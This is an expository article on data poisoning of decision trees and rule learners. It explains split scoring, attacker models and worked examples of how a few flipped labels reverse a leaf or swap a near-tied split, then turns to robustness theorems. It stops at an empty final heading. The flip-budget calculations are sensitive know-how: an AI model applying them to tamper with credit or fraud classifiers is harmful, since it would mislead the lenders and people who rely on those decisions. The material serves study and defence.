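# Data poisoning attacks on decision trees and rule-based classifiers

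## Decision trees, rule learners and the poisoning attacker

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained classifier makes errors the attacker wants. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. A learning algorithm builds the classifier from training records, each of which pairs feature values with a label. Decision trees and rule-based classifiers are among the oldest kinds. They predict by applying simple tests, usually on one feature at a time, and people can read those tests in the finished model.

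Most research on poisoning has dealt with other models. Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024), in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, name support vector machines, linear classifiers and neural networks as the usual targets. They explain the gap by noting that trees have no gradient, so attacks that follow the gradient of the classifier's error to find more damaging training data cannot be applied to them. An attack designed for trees has to exploit the steps the algorithm uses to grow them.

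### How a tree divides the input space

In a binary decision tree, each internal node holds a feature $f$ and a threshold $v$. An input $x$ goes to the left child if $x_f \le v$ and to the right child otherwise. This repeats until $x$ reaches a leaf, which gives the predicted class.

Suppose a lender's tree first compares an applicant's income with 30,000. Above that figure, the tree predicts repayment. At or below it, a second node compares existing debt with 5,000, and the tree predicts repayment for smaller debts and default for larger ones. On a chart with income along one axis and debt along the other, the first test draws a line across the whole chart at 30,000, and the second draws a line at 5,000 that stops where it meets the first. This gives three rectangles, one for each leaf. These splits are called axis-aligned because each tests one feature against one threshold and so cuts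 parallel to an axis. With more features, the rectangles become higher-dimensional boxes that cover the space without overlapping. The tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary, such as the line where debt equals a fifth of income, with a staircase of many small boxes.

A leaf predicts the majority label of the training records in its box. Records outside the box don't affect that majority, but they did help determine the box's boundaries.

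### Growing a tree

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes ID3, a greedy procedure for building a decision tree. Quinlan considered listing every tree that fits the training data and keeping the simplest, but only for small problems, because the number of such trees is finite but very large. ID3 starts with all the records in one leaf, scores every candidate split of that leaf, keeps the one with the best score, and repeats the process on each resulting subset. It stops in a subset when no split improves the score or when it reaches a limit such as a maximum depth. Quinlan's later C4.5 and the CART algorithm of Breiman and colleagues work in the same way.

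The score measures how far a split separates the classes. For a set of records $D$ in which a share $p$ has the positive label, the entropy is

$$H(D) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when all the labels agree (taking $0\log_2 0$ as 0) and 1 when they divide evenly. The information gain of a split that sends the records into subsets $D_1,\dots,D_m$ is the fall in entropy, with each subset weighted by its size:

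$$\text{Gain} = H(D)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|D_i|}{|D|}\,H(D_i).$$

ID3 and C4.5 use entropy. CART uses the same weighted difference with Gini impurity, which is $2p(1-p)$ for two classes. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022), in *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant*, write Gini impurity as $4p(1-p)$ so that it peaks at 1, as entropy does. The constant factor does not change which split the algorithm chooses.

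Quinlan's own illustration has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 of them suitable for some activity (class P) and 5 unsuitable (class N). The entropy of the whole set is

$$-\tfrac{9}{14}\log_2\tfrac{9}{14}-\tfrac{5}{14}\log_2\tfrac{5}{14}\approx 0.940.$$

Splitting on outlook gives three subsets. The five sunny mornings divide 2 to 3 and have entropy 0.971, the four overcast ones are all P and have entropy 0, and the five rainy ones divide 3 to 2 and also have entropy 0.971. The weighted average entropy is $\tfrac{10}{14}\times 0.971\approx 0.694$, so the gain is about 0.246. The table compares this with the gain for the other three attributes. It also shows the gain under the rescaled Gini impurity and the number of training records that a majority vote in each subset would get wrong.

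| Attribute | P and N in each subset | Information gain | Gini gain | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 2/3, 4/0, 3/2 | 0.246 | 0.233 | 4 |
| Humidity | 3/4, 6/1 | 0.151 | 0.184 | 4 |
| Windy | 6/2, 3/3 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 5 |
| Temperature | 2/2, 4/2, 3/1 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 5 |

Both measures rank outlook first. A plain count of errors would tie outlook with humidity and would rate a split on windy or temperature no better than no split, since a majority vote over all 14 records also makes 5 errors. Impurity measures are useful in practice because they improve as subsets become purer, even before any prediction changes. Blanc and colleagues also note that an impurity function of this kind never falls below the error rate of the majority vote, so a tree with low impurity has low error on the data used to compute it.

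After the first split, ID3 evaluates each subset separately. Humidity perfectly separates the classes among the sunny mornings, wind does so among the rainy ones, and the overcast ones need no further test. The finished tree has five leaves and does not use temperature. Humidity had the second-best score over the whole set, but the tree applies it only to the sunny mornings. This is an example of feature prioritisation, in which the best-scoring feature comes first and every later split depends on the subsets it produces.

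Candidate thresholds for numeric features are commonly the values that occur in the training data, as Calzavara and colleagues describe. The data therefore determine both the possible splits and the score of each.

Greedy search is not guaranteed to find the best tree. If the label depends on whether two binary features agree, and all four combinations are equally common, neither feature alone yields any gain. A learner that requires positive gain then stops at a single leaf, although two levels of splits would classify everything correctly. Conversely, a tree that keeps splitting until its leaves are pure will fit mislabelled records along with the rest, so many implementations grow a large tree and then prune it, deleting branches whose benefit does not justify their added complexity.

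### From tree paths to rules

Each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf can be written as an if-then rule. One path in Quinlan's tree becomes "if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is normal, then P", and the whole tree becomes five such rules, exactly one of which applies to any morning. A rule learner produces rules of this form, with or without growing a tree first. A rule covers an example when the example passes every test in its if-part. Two rules may cover the same example, and some examples may not be covered by any rule, so a rule-based classifier needs a convention for both cases.

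The simplest rule learner is the conjunction learner, which finds the features that occur in every positive training example and requires all of them. In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) studied one inside Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Each feature is the presence of a particular string of bytes in network traffic. If three worm samples contain the strings {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, d, e} and {a, b, f}, the rule is "a and b"; d is excluded because the third sample lacks it. Each further positive example can therefore only shorten the rule or leave it unchanged, and negative examples have no effect on it.

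A single conjunction cannot describe a class with several distinct forms. Sequential covering, also called "separate-and-conquer", builds a set of rules for such a class. It learns one good rule, removes the examples that rule covers, and repeats on the remainder until nothing is left to cover or a stopping criterion applies. Huynh, Fürnkranz and Beck (2023), in *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules*, trace the method back to the AQ algorithm of 1969, which looked for the best rule covering a randomly chosen example. Twenty years later, CN2 looked for the best rule over all the remaining examples, and most of its successors do the same.

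The standard case is RIPPER, which Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, developed from an earlier algorithm called IREP. To make one rule, the algorithm divides the remaining examples at random into a growing set, two thirds of them in Cohen's implementation of IREP, and a pruning set. It begins with an empty condition and adds tests one at a time, each time the one with the highest information gain (in a variant suited to rules), until the rule covers no negative example in the growing set. It then considers cutting tests off the end of the rule, and makes the cut that most improves

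$$\frac{p-n}{p+n},$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of positive and negative pruning examples that the rule covers.

Cohen adopted this formula because the old one misjudged some rules badly. IREP in effect ranked rules by $p-n$, so it preferred a rule covering 2,000 positive and 1,000 negative examples to one covering 1,000 positive and a single negative example, by 1,000 to 999. Under the new formula, the first scores 0.33 and the second 0.998. Once the set of rules is complete, RIPPER revisits each rule. According to *Rule Learning by Modularity* (2022), it builds a replacement from scratch and a revision that extends the original, then chooses among these two and the existing rule. In Cohen's tests, RIPPER's error rate was equal to or lower than that of C4.5rules, a program that derives rules from C4.5 trees, on 22 of 37 benchmark problems. Nearly three decades later, Huynh and colleagues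 still considered RIPPER the state of the art in rule learning.

With several classes, Cohen's procedure takes them in order from the rarest to the most common. It learns rules that separate the rarest class from all the others, deletes every example those rules cover, and moves on to the next class. The most common class gets no rules and becomes the default, the prediction for any input that no rule covers. In fraud detection the default is usually "legitimate", so a transaction that matches no fraud rule is classified as legitimate.

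Overlapping rules need a different convention. In an ordered rule list, the first rule that covers the input decides the prediction, so later rules apply only to inputs that no earlier rule covers. In an unordered set, all the covering rules may vote, and *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model* (2024) weights each vote by the rule's measured quality. Training is sequential under either convention, and Huynh and colleagues point out that later rules therefore rest on the examples left over by earlier ones, which may be too few for reliable statistics.

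### Forests, boosting and the place of trees today

Single trees are easy to read, but ensembles of trees usually predict better. A random forest trains many trees independently, each on a subset of the records and a subset of the features, and predicts by combining their votes. Gradient boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and sums their outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common implementations. Huynh and colleagues describe sequential covering as a special case of boosting in which an example has weight 1 until a rule covers it and 0 afterwards.

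These ensembles are still widely used for tabular data (records in rows and columns). *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets and found that gradient-boosted trees were still strong contenders. Neural networks had caught up when given enough time for tuning and ensembling, and foundation models (networks pretrained on many tables) did best on the smaller datasets. According to an August 2026 review, *The Illusion of Replacement*, foundation models have the advantage on small and medium-sized datasets whose records all come from one stable distribution, while trees and other deep-learning methods match or beat them elsewhere. Trees' lead is shrinking in some fields where they have long been the standard choice. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers by default risk better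 than CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets.

### What the attacker changes, wants and knows

An attacker may be able to change labels, change feature values, add records or keep records out. Label flipping changes only the labels. Calzavara and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a rogue mailbox and reports spam as legitimate mail, knowing that a remote filter learns from user reports. Injection adds new records and suits an attacker who can only publish material and wait for the developers to collect it. An attacker who changes features doesn't need false labels. Newsome and colleagues describe a worm author who puts needless byte strings in genuine, correctly labelled worms to mislead the learner. The most powerful attacker in the theoretical literature is the nasty-noise adversary, who sees the whole sample and replaces any chosen fraction of it with arbitrary records.

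Poisoning attackers differ in which errors they want the classifier to make and which predictions they want to stay correct. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe these aims using two input distributions, one on which the classifier should fail and another on which it should keep working.

- An availability attack is meant to lower accuracy overall, so the first distribution is the ordinary data and there is no second.
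- A targeted attack aims at one input or a few that the attacker has picked in advance, and everything else should come out as before.
- A subpopulation attack aims at a group of similar inputs, including members that the attacker has never seen, and spares the rest.
- In a backdoor attack the classifier works normally on ordinary inputs and errs on those that carry a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker.

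Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but Calzavara and colleagues assume it to get a conservative estimate of security. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who never sees the training records but has a separate sample from the same distribution and can train a comparable model on it. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the training process.

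The attacker's budget is the number or share of training records that the attacker can change or add, and it should be judged against the attacker's aim. According to Jagielski and colleagues, earlier availability and backdoor attacks needed a relatively large share of the training data, such as 10 or 20 per cent. Their own subpopulation attack on a neural network image classifier added 126 records and produced a 74 per cent error rate on one group of images, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same.

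Evasion differs from poisoning, though both can lead to the same wrong prediction. An evading attacker changes only the input at prediction time, not the training data or the classifier. For example, the tree predicts default for an applicant to the lender above who has an income of 28,000 and a debt of 9,000. The applicant can evade the classifier by reporting an income of 31,000, which moves the application into another box and changes the prediction. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the records of past loans so that the tree learns a first threshold of 27,000. The truthful application then succeeds, as does every other one between the two thresholds. A backdoor attack requires both poisoning the training data and later putting the trigger into the input.

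### Accuracy and F1

Experiments report the damage mostly in one of two measures. Accuracy is the share of test records that the classifier labels correctly. The F1 score concerns one class, usually the rarer one, and combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds) in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

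where $TP$ is the number of true positives, $FP$ of false positives and $FN$ of false negatives.

An attack can reduce accuracy only slightly while sharply lowering the F1 score. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test payments are fraudulent, and a classifier catches 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms. Its accuracy is 96 per cent and its F1 score is 0.60. After poisoning, it catches only 10, with the same 20 false alarms. Its accuracy falls to 94 per cent and its F1 score to 0.25. A classifier that never reported fraud would have an accuracy of 95 per cent, one point higher than the poisoned classifier, and an F1 score of 0.

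## How a few changed labels move one leaf or one split

An attacker who changes a few labels can reverse the prediction in an existing box or make the learner draw different boxes. The small calculations below show how many label changes each attack requires. Examples called illustrations use invented data.

### Outvoting a leaf

Take a leaf with $a$ records of the majority class and $b$ of the other class, and assume for now that the splits stay where they are. Flipping one majority record lowers $a$ by one and raises $b$ by one. After $k$ flips the count is $a-k$ against $b+k$, and the prediction changes as soon as the second number is larger. The smallest such $k$ is

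$$\left\lfloor \frac{a-b}{2} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

An injected record adds to the minority without reducing the majority, so the attacker needs $a-b+1$ of them, and all must fall inside the leaf's box. For example, if a leaf holds 7 positive and 4 negative records, flipping two positive labels leaves 5 positive and 6 negative, while injection takes four negative records, which leave 7 positive and 8 negative.

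Both formulas assume that a tie leaves the prediction unchanged. In the training algorithm that Calzavara and colleagues describe, a tied leaf predicts the positive class, so an attacker who wants a positive prediction can stop at the tie. The attacker then needs one fewer injected record, or one fewer flip if $a-b$ is even.

The number of flips needed to change a leaf's prediction depends only on the majority's lead. It takes two flips in a leaf with 500 records against 497, the same as in the leaf with 7 against 4, although far more future inputs may fall into the larger leaf. The attacker gets the most from a leaf that many inputs reach and in which the classes are almost balanced.

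Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, point out that each input follows a single path from the root, so its prediction depends only on the tests and training records along that path. Their example has 13 records with one numeric feature, and the best split, $x \le 10$, sends seven white records and two black ones to the left. No matter which two records are removed, $x \le 10$ remains a best split and the share of white records on the left stays between 5/7 and 1, so the tree still classifies an input of 5 as white. By the formulas above, changing the left leaf's prediction would take three label flips or six injected records if the split did not change.

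### Giving one record its own box

A flip can also create a new leaf, which may take far fewer flips than outvoting an old one. Suppose ten positive records have the values 10, 20, and so on up to 100 on a single feature. One leaf is enough for them, and outvoting it would take six flips. If the attacker flips only the record at 50 and the learner splits until every leaf is pure, the best first split is $x \le 50$, which leaves five positive records on the right. The next is $x \le 40$, which separates the flipped record from the four positive records on the left. With one flipped label, the finished tree predicts negative for every input above 40 and up to 50.

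A minimum leaf size prevents this. If every leaf must hold at least $m$ records, a leaf that predicts negative needs at least $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor + 1$ negative records. In a region where all the records were positive, the attacker must create all of these by flipping labels, which takes 3 flips for $m=5$ and 11 for $m=20$. C4.5's default gives little protection. It requires only that at least two of the subsets a split produces contain two or more records (Dwyer, 2007, *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*).

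A successful attack also changes more predictions when leaves are larger. With $m=5$, the only split allowed on the ten records is $x \le 50$. If the attacker flips the records at 10, 20 and 30, the left leaf has three negative records and two positive ones. The tree now predicts negative for the whole lower half, including 40 and 50, whose labels the attacker did not change.

A depth limit instead restricts the number of tests on each path through the tree. The box around the record at 50 needed two tests, one for each side. A tree limited to one test would stop after $x \le 50$, and both of its leaves would still predict positive. With more features, enclosing a record can take up to two tests per feature, though fewer are often enough. Under a depth limit, tests used to isolate a false record leave fewer for real patterns. A limit that is too low can also make the tree inaccurate. *Optimal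 Survival Trees* (2020), which covers trees that predict the time until an event, notes that a greedy tree of depth one may choose the same split however the training data vary, and still be inaccurate because the data require a tree of depth three.

Pruning removes some false boxes after the tree has grown. C4.5 estimates the true error rate of each branch from a binomial confidence interval, and replaces the branch with a leaf if the leaf has a lower estimate. The interval is wide for small leaves, so even a leaf with one record and no errors gets a fairly high estimated error rate. At the usual confidence setting of 25 per cent, the three-leaf tree with one flipped record has 3.13 estimated errors, while a single leaf for all ten records has 2.47, so pruning removes the false box. If the attacker flips the records at 50 and 60, the estimates are 3.34 for the three-leaf tree and 3.55 for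 the single leaf, so pruning keeps the box.

The same figures show a weakness in pruning. Suppose the records at 50 and 60 really are negative and the attacker flips one of them to positive. The branch that described them no longer justifies its complexity, so pruning removes it and the tree predicts positive for both. Without pruning, the flip would have changed the prediction only around the record it touched. Pruning therefore makes it easier for an attacker to erase a small genuine exception, although it makes a false one harder to create. A minimum leaf size can likewise prevent a small genuine group from getting its own leaf.

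Larger leaves also make a tree less sensitive to accidental errors. In *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, Cavus (2026) treats each label as a random draw and asks how much the positive share in a leaf of $n$ records would vary if someone collected the labels again. For a fixed tree and a true share $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)/n$, which is at most $1/(4n)$. With 25 records, the standard deviation is therefore at most 0.1. In his experiments, raising the minimum leaf size sharply reduced this variance, but the logistic loss, which measures how poor the predicted probabilities are, rose steadily as the leaves became too coarse.

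### What one flip does to a split's score

Flipping a label also changes the information gain of the splits above it. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate this with 11 records. The split sends 4 positive records and 1 negative one to the left, and 2 positive and 4 negative ones to the right. The entropy before the split is 0.994. The left side has entropy 0.722 and the right side 0.918, so the gain is

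$$0.994-\left(\tfrac{5}{11}\times 0.722+\tfrac{6}{11}\times 0.918\right)\approx 0.165.$$

There are four kinds of single flip. The gain depends only on the counts, so flipping any record of the same kind has the same effect on this split.

| Flip | Left, positive/negative | Right, positive/negative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4/1 | 2/4 | 0.165 |
| Positive to negative on the left | 3/2 | 2/4 | 0.05 |
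| Negative to positive on the left | 5/0 | 2/4 | 0.44 |
| Positive to negative on the right | 4/1 | 1/5 | 0.31 |
| Negative to positive on the right | 4/1 | 3/3 | 0.07 |

The first of these flips removes more than two thirds of the gain without changing the majority on either side. The flip does no harm if the learner keeps the split, but another split may now score higher. The flip also changes that other split's score, by an amount that depends on which side of it the record lies. Finding out whether a flip replaces the best split therefore requires recalculating both gains, and Calzavara and colleagues built their attack on this comparison.

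One label has much less effect in a large node. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, the flip that lowered the gain from 0.165 to 0.05 lowers it only to about 0.150. Calzavara and colleagues observe that a single flip is therefore unlikely to replace the split at the root and more likely to replace one deep in the tree, where few records remain. Changing a split near the root takes more flips, but more inputs pass through it.

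The impurity measure also affects how strongly a split's score reacts to a rare label. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, argue that entropy is less stable than Gini impurity because its curve is very steep near zero. Flipping one label in a pure set of 100 records shows the difference in steepness, raising entropy from 0 to 0.081 and Gini impurity, rescaled to peak at 1, from 0 to 0.040.

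A steeper measure can still produce more stable trees, however. A third measure, DKM, is defined as $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ and rises to 0.199 after the same flip, so by this reasoning it should be the least stable of the three. Yet Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, found that it made C4.5 more stable and more accurate than the default criterion did. They tested it on 16 datasets using active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which records to have labelled. Dwyer had expected an improvement because DKM's ranking of two-way splits does not depend on how common each class is in the training data.

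### Two labels that change twenty predictions

Flipping a record's label can change which feature the tree splits on, which can affect predictions for records that have little in common with the flipped one. For example, suppose a tree limited to one split is trained on 100 records with two binary features, A and B. The attacker flips the labels of two records with A = 1 and B = 0 from positive to negative.

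| A, B | Original labels, positive/negative | After two flips | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 38/2 | 38/2 | positive | positive |
| 1, 0 | 6/4 | 4/6 | positive | negative |
| 0, 1 | 5/5 | 5/5 | negative | positive |
| 0, 0 | 2/38 | 2/38 | negative | negative |

On the original data, a split on A gives one group with 44 positives and 6 negatives and another with 7 positives and 43 negatives, for a gain of 0.443. A split on B gives groups of 43 to 7 and 8 to 42, for a gain of 0.390, so the learner splits on A. After one label flip, both splits give groups of 43 to 7 and 7 to 43, so their gains are equal. After a second flip, the gain is 0.390 for A and 0.443 for B, so the learner splits on B.

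The new tree gives a different prediction for 20 of the 100 records. Ten of them have A = 1 and B = 0, like the flipped records. The other ten have A = 0 and B = 1. The attacker changed no labels in that second group, so checking its training records would reveal no false labels. Changing the prediction of the original leaf for A = 1 would have taken 20 flips, because that leaf had 44 positive records and 6 negative ones.

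The change barely affects accuracy. On the 100 original labels, the tree that tests A gets 87 right and the tree that tests B gets 85. The whole loss comes from the group with A = 1 and B = 0, where errors rise from 4 to 6. In the group with A = 0 and B = 1, all ten predictions change, but the number of errors stays at 5 because half the labels are positive. An attacker who wants a particular person in that group to receive a positive prediction can therefore succeed with two flips and almost no visible loss of accuracy.

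The attack works because A and B were nearly tied. Dwyer attributes instability in general to such near-ties. When the runner-up's score is close enough to the winner's, a small change in the data makes the runner-up the best split, and the whole subtree below it may then change. Li and Belford (2002), in *Instability of decision tree classification algorithms*, defined the relative sensitivity of two splits as the smallest change in the data that may make the better one worse than the other. If only label flips are allowed, the relative sensitivity here is two flips. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, ten flips produce a tie and the eleventh reverses the order. The number of flips needed to reverse the order grows with the dataset but remains close to 1 per cent of the records.

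### When the order of tests matters

A tree of depth two would reduce the number of changed predictions from 20 to 10. It tests both features on every path, so it has one leaf for each row of the table, whichever feature comes first. The two flips still reverse the leaf with A = 1 and B = 0, as the leaf formula predicts for a 6 to 4 majority, but they don't affect the leaf with A = 0 and B = 1. All 10 changed predictions are therefore in the group whose labels the attacker altered.

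Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, use the same fact to compare trees. They represent each tree as a collection of paths, and two trees that make the same tests in a different order can have identical collections. Comparing those trees node by node from the root would show nothing in common.

A new first split often leads to different tests further down, because it sends different records to each side. Quinlan's weather tree might not test humidity at all if it had another attribute at the root. For numeric features, the best threshold can differ from one subset to another. The order of the tests therefore matters when the two roots lead to different tests below. It also matters when a depth limit, a minimum leaf size or pruning stops the tree before it has made all the relevant tests.

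### How unstable tree learners are in practice

Dwyer showed that adding a single training record can greatly change a decision tree. He took 142 medical records about lymph nodes, each with 18 attributes, and trained C4.5 on 106 of them. The pruned tree had 5 tests and 8 leaves and used 4 of the attributes. After he added one randomly chosen record, the new tree had 9 tests and 13 leaves, used 8 attributes, and had a different attribute at the root. Dwyer and Holte found only one path with the same set of tests in both trees. When Dwyer repeated the experiment with each of the other unused records, 27 of the resulting trees differed from the original, though there were only six distinct trees in all.

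These were ordinary records, and different trees can make the same predictions. Dwyer separates structural stability, the similarity of the trees themselves, from semantic stability, the share of inputs on which their predictions agree. He describes engineers who used decision trees to find the causes of low yield in a factory. Successive batches of data produced radically different trees, and the engineers lost confidence in them even though the predictions were accurate. An attacker needs to change predictions, so counting different trees overstates the danger.

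Cavus measured changes in the predictions directly. For three credit and marketing datasets, he estimated a probability for each label, drew 200 new sets of labels from those probabilities and trained a tree on each. He then divided the variance of the predicted probabilities into variance within leaves and variance from changes in the tree's structure.

| Dataset | Within leaves | From changes in structure | Ratio |
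|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit | 0.000096 | 0.001473 | 15.3 |
| Bank marketing | 0.000120 | 0.001520 | 12.7 |
| Home equity loans | 0.001511 | 0.010521 | 7.0 |

Changes in structure caused the most variation in every case. They gave the predicted probability a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points for the home equity loans and about 4 points for the other two datasets. The leaf formulas at the start of this section hold the splits fixed, so they leave out this larger source of variation. However, the experiment redrew all the labels at random, so it doesn't measure the effect of a few carefully chosen flips.

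Rayegan and colleagues report much greater disagreement, but their runs used different random seeds and so labelled different examples, which is a larger change than flipping a label or two. Their programs learned small trees from at most 200 labelled examples to recommend settings for software projects. Over 127 datasets, 20 repeated runs gave sufficiently similar predictions on only 364 of 12,700 test cases with the default settings, and on 1,740 with better ones. The trees varied as much in structure with the better settings as with the defaults.

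The physics review *Boosted decision trees* (2022) reports that the different trees resulting from small changes perform equally well when the training sample is large enough, but that the variation can be very large on small samples. Equal overall performance is weak reassurance against a targeted attack, since the tree that tested A and the tree that tested B in the 100-record illustration differed by only two points in accuracy.

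Researchers have also tried to make decision trees more stable. *Improving Stability of Decision Trees* (Last, Maimon and Minkov, 2002) describes a method that requires every node on the same level to test the same feature and uses significance tests to grow the tree. The resulting trees were reasonably accurate, and they were smaller and more stable than those from methods that combine several models. Bertsimas and Digalakis trained a collection of trees and picked the most stable using a measure of the distance between them. Across six medical datasets, stability improved by 38 per cent on average and predictive power fell by 4.6 per cent.

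Replacing the greedy search may be less useful. *Optimal Survival Trees* compared greedy trees with trees optimised as a whole and found that small changes to the training features affected the accuracy of both in similar ways. Bertsimas and Digalakis suggest that instability is common wherever many different models have similar predictive power, because a slight change in the data can then change which one is chosen. This could explain the result, since a better search would still have to choose among such models.

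### Why a linear classifier reacts differently

A linear classifier draws one boundary across the whole input space, and usually every training record affects its position. A simple version assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearer. For example, suppose ten records have the values 10, 20, and so on up to 100, with the lower five negative and the upper five positive. The class means are 30 and 80, so the boundary lies at 55. If an attacker flips the record at 100 to negative, the means become 41.7 and 75, and the boundary moves to 58.3. The classifier still predicts positive at 100, but its predictions between 55 and 58.3, far from the false label, change from positive to negative.

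By contrast, a tree grown to purity on the same data keeps its first split at 50 and adds another at 90. It predicts negative for everything above 90, so the error appears around the false label.

The difference is larger with extreme values. Suppose the attacker leaves the ten labels alone and injects one negative record at 1,000. The mean of the negative class jumps to 191.7, above the positive mean of 80, and the linear classifier now predicts positive for all ten original records. The tree adds a split at 100 and classifies all ten correctly, because its splits depend on the order of the values, not the distances between them. Classifying by class means is unusually sensitive to outliers. Other linear methods limit the influence of a single record, but they still combine all the features into one boundary, so moving it can change predictions for inputs in many places.

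Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev (2019), in *Stability of decision trees and logistic regression*, bound the hypothesis stability of a tree with $v$ leaves by $1/v$. Hypothesis stability is the expected change in loss at a random input when one training record is removed. They compare trees with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the training records closest to the input, because the records in a leaf act as those neighbours. On average a leaf receives $1/v$ of the inputs, so the bound describes a change confined to one leaf. It doesn't describe Dwyer's medical data, where adding one record changed the test at the root.

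## What theorems say about adversarial noise in tree learning

Each calculation above follows one attack on one small dataset, whereas a theorem about adversarial noise covers every attack within a stated budget, on any data that meet its assumptions. Most of these theorems bound the average error over all inputs, so an attack that concentrates on one region can still cause high error there.

### Two kinds of adversary

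Learning theorists express the budget as a noise rate $\eta$, the share of training records that an adversary controls. Under malicious noise, each record has probability $\eta$ of falling under the adversary's control, and the adversary can replace it with anything. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) introduced a stronger model, nasty noise, in *PAC learning with nasty noise*. It lets the adversary choose which records to corrupt after seeing the whole sample, so the adversary can use the whole budget on one group of inputs. Label flipping is a special case of nasty noise.

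*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee as $\eta/(1-\eta)$ under malicious noise and $2\eta$ under nasty noise. At a noise rate $\eta$ of 5 per cent, these are 5.3 and 10 per cent. For efficient algorithms that must work for every distribution of inputs, nasty noise is essentially no harder than malicious noise. Any class of functions that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise at the same rate, with an additional error of about $\eta$. Nasty noise is harder when the distribution is fixed, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, the tolerable rate of nasty noise can be smaller than that of malicious noise by an arbitrarily large factor.

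These results concern the best available algorithm, which need not resemble ID3 or CART. The paper also shows that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for learners that ignore contradictory pairs (two records with the same features and opposite labels). Greedy tree learners do not ignore them, because adding a contradictory pair to a pure subset makes it impure and lowers the score of the split that produced it.

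### How useful the splits must be

The main theorem about tree learners themselves comes from the 2022 paper by Blanc and colleagues. It assumes that every box the tree might form has at least one useful split, unless all the labels in the box already agree. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if an input passes a test and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one. The test has advantage $\gamma$ in a box if

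$$|\mathrm{Cov}(h(x),y)| \ge \gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(y).$$

Dividing by the variance simplifies the condition to a difference of at least $\gamma$ between the share of positive records that pass the test and the share of negative records that do. In the earlier 100-record example, 44 of the 51 positive records and 6 of the 49 negative ones had A = 1, so feature A had an advantage of $0.86-0.12=0.74$.

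The assumption fails in the earlier example where the label depends on whether two binary features agree. It also fails when the features do not determine the label, as in the 100-record illustration, where half the records with A = 0 and B = 1 were positive and no further test could separate them. The theorem therefore suits data whose correct labels follow from the features. Ordinary labelling errors must count towards $\eta$ along with the attacker's changes.

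Blanc and colleagues prove that the assumption holds when the features are binary and independent, raising a feature never turns a positive label negative, and some tree with $s$ leaves gives the correct labels. In that case, $\gamma$ is at least $1/\log s$. For a 16-leaf tree whose features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, this lower bound is 1/4.

### The guarantee and its proof

The theorem concerns a target error $\varepsilon$. If the rate of nasty noise is at most of order $\varepsilon\gamma$, an impurity-based learner that grows a tree with

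$$\exp\!\left(O\!\left(\frac{1}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}\right)\right)$$

leaves reaches an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on clean data. The learner always splits the leaf that offers the largest gain, weighted by the leaf's share of the data. It does not prune.

The proof treats tree growing as boosting, in which many slightly useful classifiers combine into an accurate one. Kearns and Mansour had analysed trees this way in 1996, without noise, by regarding each split as a weak classifier. With Gini impurity scaled to peak at 1, a split gains at least $16\,\mathrm{Cov}(h(x),y)^2$ within its leaf. Suppose noise has changed a share $\eta_\ell$ of the distribution in leaf $\ell$. This alters the variance of the labels by at most $\eta_\ell$ and the covariance by at most $2\eta_\ell$, so some split still has a covariance of at least

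$$\gamma\,\mathrm{Var}(y)-3\eta_\ell$$

on the corrupted data.

Averaged over the leaves, $\eta_\ell$ is at most $2\eta$ and the variance is at least half the tree's error on the corrupted data. The average covariance is therefore at least $\gamma/2$ times that error, minus $6\eta$. As long as the error is at least $12\eta/\gamma+\varepsilon$, the average covariance is at least $\gamma\varepsilon/2$, and splitting every leaf would lower the tree's impurity by at least $4\gamma^2\varepsilon^2$.

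The learner splits only one leaf at a time, but it takes the best one. With $s$ leaves, that split achieves at least a $1/s$ share of the total. The gains add up to at least

$$4\gamma^2\varepsilon^2\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1t\right)\ge 4\gamma^2\varepsilon^2\ln t$$

after $t$ steps. Impurity starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the process must end by the time $t$ reaches $\exp(1/(4\gamma^2\varepsilon^2))$. At that point, the error on clean data is below

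$$\eta+\frac{12\eta}{\gamma}+\varepsilon.$$

Using entropy as the impurity function changes only the constants. The argument applies only to impurity functions whose graphs curve by at least some fixed amount everywhere, so it does not cover a plain count of errors, whose graph is two straight lines.

### The guarantee in numbers

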